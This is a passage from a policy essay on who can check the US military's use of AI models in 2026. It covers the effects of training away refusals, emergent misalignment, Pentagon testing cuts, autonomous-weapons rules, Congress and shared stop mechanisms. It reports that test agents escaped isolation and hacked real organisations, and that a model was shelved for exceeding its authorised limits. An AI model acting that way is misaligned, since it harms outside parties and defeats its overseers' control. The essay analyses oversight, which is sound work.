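| 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| 89.6% | −8.5% | −4.1% |
| 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
| 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

Removing most of the refusals hurt the model's performance only a little, but removing the last few hurt it much more. The most heavily altered version even answered fewer questions than the original. A user would have trouble noticing the damage, because the altered models reasoned at the same length but were wrong more often. The damage also varied by subject. At the setting in the table's third row, the score on questions about the C-130 transport aircraft fell by 16 percent. The score on one set of combat medicine questions did not fall, so a test team that checked only those questions would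 have approved the model.

*Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) gives a milder picture. It describes a model whose refusals interfered with court work. After the researchers removed the refusals, the model's scores on three standard tests moved by at most one point, though its score on a truthfulness test fell by 7.1. The altered model also wrote some better summaries, because the original had sometimes left out important details of the crime. An intelligence analyst could lose facts in the same way, so leaving refusals in place also carries a risk of malfunction.

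Changes in judgement may be harder to detect than lost accuracy. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared two open models with versions altered to remove refusals. He had all four bet on whether 60 Polish shares would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. The altered models bet on a rise more often, by 12 percentage points in one family and 7 in the other, even though the originals had never refused this task and so there were no refusals to remove. Both altered models also used fewer words of doubt when asked to criticise their own decisions. Their confidence figures were slightly lower than the original's in one family and higher in the other.

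Fafuła's paper is a draft by one independent researcher, and betting on shares is very different from identifying trucks. But an analyst who has learned how much to trust a model when it answers "probably a launcher" would have to relearn this after such a change, and nothing in the model's answers would show that.

Retraining can have wider effects than intended. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a study from OpenAI, also reports that a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o, which the company had trained to help without refusing for internal tests, recommended suicide to users unprompted. The researchers think the helpful-only training probably caused this. Further training on harmless human-written data made the behaviour worse.

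These results matter for the contractor who retrains the Army's model to recognise tankers. Accurate pictures of trucks are much less dangerous as training data than deliberately bad code, and the OpenAI study found that a misaligned model could recover after training on as few as 120 good examples. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which attempted repairs only hid the problem, so that models passed standard tests but misbehaved when a particular context triggered it. It adds that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

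Most of this evidence comes from fairly small open models that somebody altered after their developers had finished them. A developer can instead leave out unwanted refusals during training. FitzGerald and colleagues, whose company builds military models, recommend a version of this for such models. The helpful-only GPT-4o shows that developers can be surprised too, but OpenAI had the training records and tools to investigate, which an agency working alone on someone else's model would lack. So if the Pentagon wants a model that rarely refuses, its safest course is probably to have the developer make it and then to test it thoroughly.

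### The Pentagon's testers

Thorough testing requires staff, and the Pentagon has cut its best-known testing office. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over failed weapons, to check independently whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant work that slowed weapons delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reports his estimate that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

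The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. The office's civilian positions, totalled from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 the following month, then rose to 45 in January 2026. Its oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The office's staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes than before, subjects they knew too little about, or both. They thought this made troops more likely to receive weapons with unrecorded faults. GAO also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of the office's work.

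Members of the House and Senate armed services committees put the budget cut at almost 80 percent in an August letter published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). They complained that the Pentagon had offered no analysis to justify the cut, and that the testing office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Although these members are critics of the cuts, the missing reports matter to the safety argument because, without them, neither outside engineers nor vendors whose software is inside a weapon can learn which weapons failed their tests.

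The office oversees weapons programmes, so its troubles are weak evidence of how well the Pentagon tests a language model that summarises documents. They would matter more if AI went into missile defence, as Michael wants. Even then, the office might miss a programme, because some weapons follow a faster route to production and only 15 of about 110 such efforts were on its list in February 2026. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use that route to avoid some tests.

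When Michael took over the Pentagon's AI work in 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office lost its direct line to the deputy secretary of defense. Some analysts warned that this could bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, one of its senior officials, says in Federal News Network's *CDAO's Andrew Mapes on accelerating AI adoption departmentwide* (2026) that the change has let the office move "much more quickly". Both may be right, since an office can deliver models faster while people who want more testing have less access to the department's leaders.

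For an audit published on 14 October, GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, which call for monitoring in real time. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after it was fielded.

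Ten projects are a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the principles come from a memorandum that does not bind anyone. The uncertainty about monitoring is still serious, because the model that mistook tankers for launchers would have passed a test before delivery. The group that teaches staff to apply the principles had permission to hire 10 people and had hired three by February. GAO reported that the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the other seven posts.

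The Pentagon has these weaknesses in 2026, but a government could correct them. Congress could pay for more testers, and the department could require every unit to log its model's mistakes. GAO argued in December 2025 that better policies could bring testers into programmes early enough to help developers as well as report failures. By August 2026 the department had addressed none of the 13 recommendations in that report, according to the congressional letter. Until it rebuilds this capacity, shutting out vendors would leave more of this work to a department that has cut the staff who do it.

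### The vendors' own agents

OpenAI and Anthropic know more about their models than any customer does, but that did not keep the models under control in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had meant the agents to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

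At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly. The tests dated back to April. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

Both companies ran the computers, could read what the agents were doing and could stop them at any time. No vendor has these advantages with a static model on a military network. Even so, OpenAI identified its agents only after the victim had reported an attack. So vendor access does not guarantee that anyone notices a malfunction quickly, and a commander has some reason to doubt a company's promise to watch over a model in the field.

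The comparison is limited because these agents had hacking tasks and much more freedom than a program that labels pictures of trucks. But the Pentagon's July 2025 contracts were for agents. If it gives similar models the same freedom on its own networks, its staff will have to catch such behaviour while knowing less than OpenAI about how the models work. OpenAI also had the records to investigate afterwards and let outsiders examine them, which a unit that kept no logs could not have done.

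In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had also shelved one of its own models, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. This is good evidence that a developer can find a dangerous fault and give up revenue because of it. It is weaker evidence of how developers behave without outside scrutiny, because the decision followed a summer of public incidents and a Senate inquiry into the company.

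When a vendor shelves a model, as OpenAI did, a military customer benefits without having to do anything. An official following Hegseth's January instruction to put speed first might have fielded that model if OpenAI had offered it. However, OpenAI could not have shelved a static copy already running on a classified network.

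## Through December 2026: checks that do not depend on the vendor's goodwill

Suppose the Pentagon has full control of a model. It holds the weights, has trained away the refusals, runs the filters and keeps the logs. A defense secretary wants the model to compile a file on everyone who attended a series of protests, using purchased location records. The secretary also wants a drone to fly over a town and attack anyone the model classifies as an enemy fighter. No vendor is in a position to object. The people who might still stop the secretary work in the Pentagon, Congress, the courts and the armed forces, and they differ greatly in what they can find out.

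### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The drone would come under Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Before formal development, an autonomous weapon needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It needs approval again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the research official. These officials must verify that the weapon has been tested realistically, that lawyers have reviewed it and that operators can switch off its functions. The weapon must also break off an attack, or prompt an operator for input, if it cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended.

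This is a reasonable guard against malfunction, but US policy does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. The directive's main requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not mean that a person has to approve each strike. Some weapons are also exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack by hitting objects such as missiles. The system in Michael's 90-second example would probably be exempt if the missiles were aimed at a military base.

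The directive does not apply to the protest files, because it excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It also does not require senior review for a model that proposes targets to a person, because a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when software has found and ranked them. A weapon meets that definition even if the officer spends 20 seconds on each suggestion.

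All the reviewers work inside the Pentagon, and one of them is Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Any of the four can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", a provision Human Rights Watch (2023) calls a loophole. Outsiders know little about how the process has worked. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver.

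A deputy secretary signed the directive, and a successor can replace it. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the defense secretary 90 days from 5 June 2026 to update it. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the department has issued the new version. NSPM-11 also cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it, which included a list of prohibited uses.

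The military can also change its rules without telling the public. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The two statements are compatible, since the doctrine describes the future. But the latest public edition dates from 2018, so a citizen could not have checked either statement.

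Hegseth's September memorandum on counter-drone weapons shows how a secretary can pressure reviewers without abolishing the review. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing such weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Speed makes sense when drones are attacking a base. If Hegseth applied the same rule to the drone over the town, an official who doubted the model would have 10 days to explain the doubt in writing, knowing that the secretary wanted the weapon.

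### Congress and its money

Congress can hold hearings, demand documents, reject nominees and withhold funding. Its defense and intelligence committees receive classified information, but not all of it reaches every member. For "waived" special access programs, the secretary can limit reports to a committee's chair, its senior opposition member, its staff director and a security manager. The few members who hear about a waived program may object to it, but they cannot describe it to their colleagues. Patell and Guest suggest prohibiting waived status for any program that uses AI to develop weapons. If the secretary does not report the protest files, the committees depend on an insider to tell them.

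The laws on the use of force assume that people do the fighting. Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill to reform war powers would have defined a significant armed conflict as an operation "involving members of the armed forces" for more than a week. Machines could finish an attack in a day with no soldiers present, and the President could argue that the law did not apply.

Congress can also forbid spending on a named purpose. In the 1980s it barred the government from funding the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. White House staff got around the ban with money from secret arms sales to Iran. The ban kept ordinary budget money out of the war and made the evasion a scandal when it came out. A spending ban would be a weaker protection against the protest files, because a model can do the work so cheaply that the cost would go unnoticed in a defense budget of more than a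 trillion dollars.

Congress has more influence over large projects. The administration has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, within a $350 billion package that the Senate could pass by a simple majority outside the annual budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that Senate appropriators want to move part of the wider request into the annual bills, where committees can reconsider it every year. An agency with its own data centres would depend less on vendors, so this funding vote also affects how much a vendor's refusal could matter later.

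War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress cannot enforce its own requirements against a president who disobeys a statute, and has to use funding, investigations or impeachment instead. The essay, which is critical of the administration, says the administration has already refused to follow some recent directions from Congress. Removing a president requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Senate has never removed one.

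### The 2026 bills

In June, Democratic members of Congress introduced several bills on military AI. The one that went furthest came from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted much of it into the committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual law that sets Pentagon policy. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would:

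- write the review in Directive 3000.09 into law;
- require that operators can supervise a system, intervene and end an attack;
- require records of how a system selected its targets;
- create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so its sponsors were not trying to keep the technology out of war. If the draft became law, a secretary could no longer remove the review of the drone with a signature. It would do less about the protest files, because its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. It also gives new duties to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

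Another part of the draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and authority over operational tests. A command whose purpose is to field these weapons has less reason to fail them than an outside tester would. On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to prepare a similar command by October 2027. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the President could create it without a vote and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate would still have to confirm its four-star commander, which would give senators a chance to ask for conditions.

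None of these provisions was law in mid-November. The House narrowly passed its version of the defense bill in July. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version that month in protest over the war with Iran, and it had not moved by October. Defense Daily's *Industry Groups ‘Urge’ Congress To Block Stock Buyback Restriction* shows that lawmakers were still aiming for a negotiated text after the November elections. If they don't pass one before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bills lapse and the legislative process starts over.

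Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) puts Reed in line to chair the Senate committee, so one of the draft's main sponsors would control the next draft. But Democrats had won at least 255 House seats and 55 Senate seats by 12 November, and overriding a veto takes 290 and 67 votes if every member votes. A limit the President dislikes therefore has its best chance inside a bill he needs. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress asks Congress to put its proposed limits in the defense bill.

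### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

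These measures concern how companies supervise themselves. An outside auditor might usefully find a hidden loyalty in a model before the military buys it. But an auditor of OpenAI cannot see what an analyst does with the company's model on a classified network, and the reported terms do not limit the government's own uses. Trump also said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). If Clayton also oversees the accord, the companies will answer to the head of agencies that use their models.

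### Inspectors, judges and soldiers

The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates waste and abuse inside the department, can read classified files and interview staff, and perhaps has the best chance of finding the protest files. The inspector general cannot order anyone to delete them, and the secretary may block an investigation that touches intelligence or operational plans, although Congress must then be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Even so, in December 2025 the office reported that Secretary Hegseth had broken department rules by using the messaging app Signal to discuss a planned strike, though he kept his job.

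A judge can order the government to stop, but only if someone sues and shows a personal injury. Anthropic could sue because Hegseth had publicly announced what he was doing to it, whereas the people in the protest files would not know they had a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the agency would intercept their messages. The families of people killed by the drone would know about their injury, but US courts have usually declined to judge the choice of targets abroad.

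Members of the armed forces have a duty to refuse plainly criminal orders. The Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court presume that any other order was lawful, so a soldier who disobeys one bears the risk of being wrong. In 1971 a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley of murdering villagers at My Lai, in Vietnam, and rejected his defence that he had followed orders. An order to shoot unarmed villagers is easy to recognise as a crime. A technician ordered to match location records with a list of names may assume that the department's lawyers have approved the order, and they may have. The drone's crew would know that the weapon chooses its own targets but not whom it will choose.

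Refusing is also harder for people who expect to be punished. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all veterans of the military or the intelligence agencies, told troops in a video that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this "seditious behavior", and the Pentagon investigated one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Kelly and Senator Elissa Slotkin, another of the six, later introduced two of the bills on military AI. A law-following model could refuse illegal orders in place of soldiers who are no longer there, but in this example the secretary has already had the model retrained not to refuse.

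### China

A Chinese AI company has little room to refuse its government. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and executives know that defying the government in public is risky. In 2020 regulators halted the share sale of the finance company Ant Group less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. The Chinese military can also use models whose makers never agreed to supply it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the army had adapted Meta's open model Llama, whose licence prohibited military use.

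Rosen writes that Chinese state-affiliated commentators treated the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon as proof that China's fusion of civilian and military technology gives it an advantage. They have a point about speed, because no Chinese vendor is likely to hold up a contract over surveillance. But the Pentagon found other suppliers within days, so the quarrel barely delayed the United States.

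China is a poor test of what happens when a state loses only the check that vendors provide, because it also lacks competitive elections, courts that can overrule the Communist Party and a press free to expose abuses. The comparison mainly shows how much the case for full government control in the United States relies on those institutions working.

### Five ways to share control

Some proposals would give a vendor part of the control, but President Trump's June memorandum tells agencies to prevent this. They must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that personnel depend on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. It is unclear whether that exception for approved changes would also allow a stop the government had agreed to in a contract. The memorandum directs agencies to end contracts,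 as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against this policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders responsible for protecting civil liberties, but it creates no right enforceable in court. Congress could change much of this with a statute.

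**Limits in law.** Congress could require agencies to get a warrant before they build profiles of Americans from purchased data, and could require a person's approval before a weapon attacks people. These limits would apply to every model, including those the government builds itself, and no company would have to defend them alone. The best objection is that nobody can write them well enough. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) reports that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A loose definition leaves the decision to the executive's lawyers, as happened with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, while a strict one could accidentally prohibit a useful missile defence. I think the objection is stronger for weapons than for purchased data, because a warrant requirement does not depend on defining a new technology.

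**Logs that Congress can inspect.** Wei and Shu want the state to log the model version, prompts, human interventions and results of each use. The state could alter a log that only it holds, so Congress would need a way to detect changes. In a tamper-evident log, software gives each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone deletes the protest search, the codes that follow no longer match. The Pentagon would send the latest code to a congressional committee each day, which would make it very hard to rewrite earlier entries unnoticed. The committee could inspect the prompts at the Pentagon without keeping a copy that spies might steal.

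The main weakness is that a log records only what passes through it. The secretary's staff could copy the weights to another computer and run the search there. The log would also be hard to review. If a tenth of the Pentagon's three million personnel sent ten prompts a day, it would grow by three million entries daily, and a committee would need software and trained staff to search it. The committee might find the protest files only after people had lost their jobs or gone to prison because of them.

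Congress could create an independent board with access to the logs and the power to suspend a use while it investigates. Members with fixed terms, chosen by both parties, would have less to lose than a vendor that wants the next contract. But divided control can cause confusion, as the armed forces argued about custody of nuclear weapons. The Constitution also makes the President commander in chief, and a court might strike down a law that let a board halt the use of a weapon during a war.

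A board also depends on its members staying in office. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counterterrorism surveillance, and left it with too few members to begin new work. Letting a board stop only domestic surveillance would avoid most of the military objection, but its members could still be removed.

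**Consent from two parties.** The law could require two separate approvals for a few uses. One precedent is the court that has approved some national security wiretaps since 1978. Engineers could enforce the rule by encrypting a model and dividing the key between the Pentagon and a court, so that neither could run it alone. But a general model does thousands of jobs, and the key would unlock all of them. Staff who unlocked the model to plan supply routes could also use it to search for protesters.

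Divided keys are better suited to rare decisions that can wait, such as releasing a version without refusals. Patell and Guest make a related suggestion for models trained to respect other countries' sovereignty. They would audit any removal of that protection and let as few people as possible use the altered model.

**A duty on vendors to report.** The law could require vendors to report serious faults to a repository like the one in the Senate draft, and suspected abuses to the inspector general and the committees. Reporting does not disable anything, so this duty would fit the June memorandum better than a stop controlled by the vendor. But the vendor of a static model sees almost nothing of its use, and a military that dislikes reports can favor vendors who see less. The duty would be more useful if it also covered what the vendor does see, such as a request to remove a refusal or loosen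 a filter. Under that duty, if the secretary had asked a vendor to train away the refusals on domestic surveillance, Congress would have heard about it before anyone built the first file. The secretary could best avoid the duty by retraining an open model without asking its developer.

### What a second stop would achieve

An example with invented numbers shows when it helps to let either the government or the vendor stop a use of a model. Suppose the model runs in the vendor's cloud, where both can halt a request. The government misses 10 percent of malfunctions and the vendor misses 50 percent. When officials deliberately misuse the model, the government misses 100 percent, because it gave the order. Harm gets through only if both parties miss it, so their miss rates multiply if the misses are independent.

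| Case | Government misses | Vendor misses | Harm that gets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malfunction | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Deliberate misuse, with the vendor under pressure | 100% | 90% | 90% |

The second stop also blocks more legitimate uses. Suppose the government wrongly halts 1 percent of them and the vendor independently halts 2 percent. A legitimate use goes ahead only if neither halts it, which happens 0.99 × 0.98 = 97.02 percent of the time, so together they halt about 3 percent.

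In a hypothetical year with 10,000 legitimate uses, 100 malfunctions and 10 abuses, adding the vendor's stop would prevent five more malfunctions and five abuses, or only one abuse if the vendor is under pressure. It would also cause 198 more wrongful stops. If each of those delayed a search of phone records by an hour, the harm would be small. If one of them prevented a missile from being intercepted, the harm could outweigh everything the second stop achieved that year. An outside stop can therefore be justified for bulk surveillance but harder to justify for missile defence, even when the numbers are the same.

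The 5 percent figure for malfunctions assumes that the vendor is as likely to catch a fault the government has missed as any other fault. That assumption is wrong if both rely on the same tests or the same out-of-date satellite picture. If the vendor misses 90 percent of the faults that the government misses, 9 percent get through. If it misses all of them, 10 percent get through and the second stop adds only wrongful stops. Fewer than 5 percent could also get through, because a vendor that searches its training data may catch the faults that field tests overlook.

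In deliberate misuse, the government's rate is fixed at 100 percent, so the result depends entirely on the vendor. But the vendor's rate depends partly on the government, because the vendor would be stopping its own customer. Anthropic faced penalties from the Pentagon in 2026, and the Commerce Department also reportedly put export controls on two of the company's models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). Whatever the reason for those controls, a vendor deciding whether to halt an operation would know that many officials, including some outside the Pentagon, can damage its business.

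The calculation underestimates how much misuse gets through when a static model runs on a government network, because the vendor cannot intervene in real time. Once the Pentagon has removed the model's trained refusals, all of the deliberate misuse gets through.

A third party outside the contract would help more than a vendor more willing to resist pressure. Suppose a vendor under pressure misses 90 percent of abuses, and an inspector independently misses 60 percent. Adding the inspector reduces the share of abuses that go undetected from 90 percent to 54 percent. If the president can dismiss the inspector, and fear of dismissal raises the inspector's miss rate to 90 percent, 81 percent go undetected. Federal judges with life tenure, or a committee chaired by the opposing party, are harder to intimidate, but they would miss every abuse that nobody reported to them.
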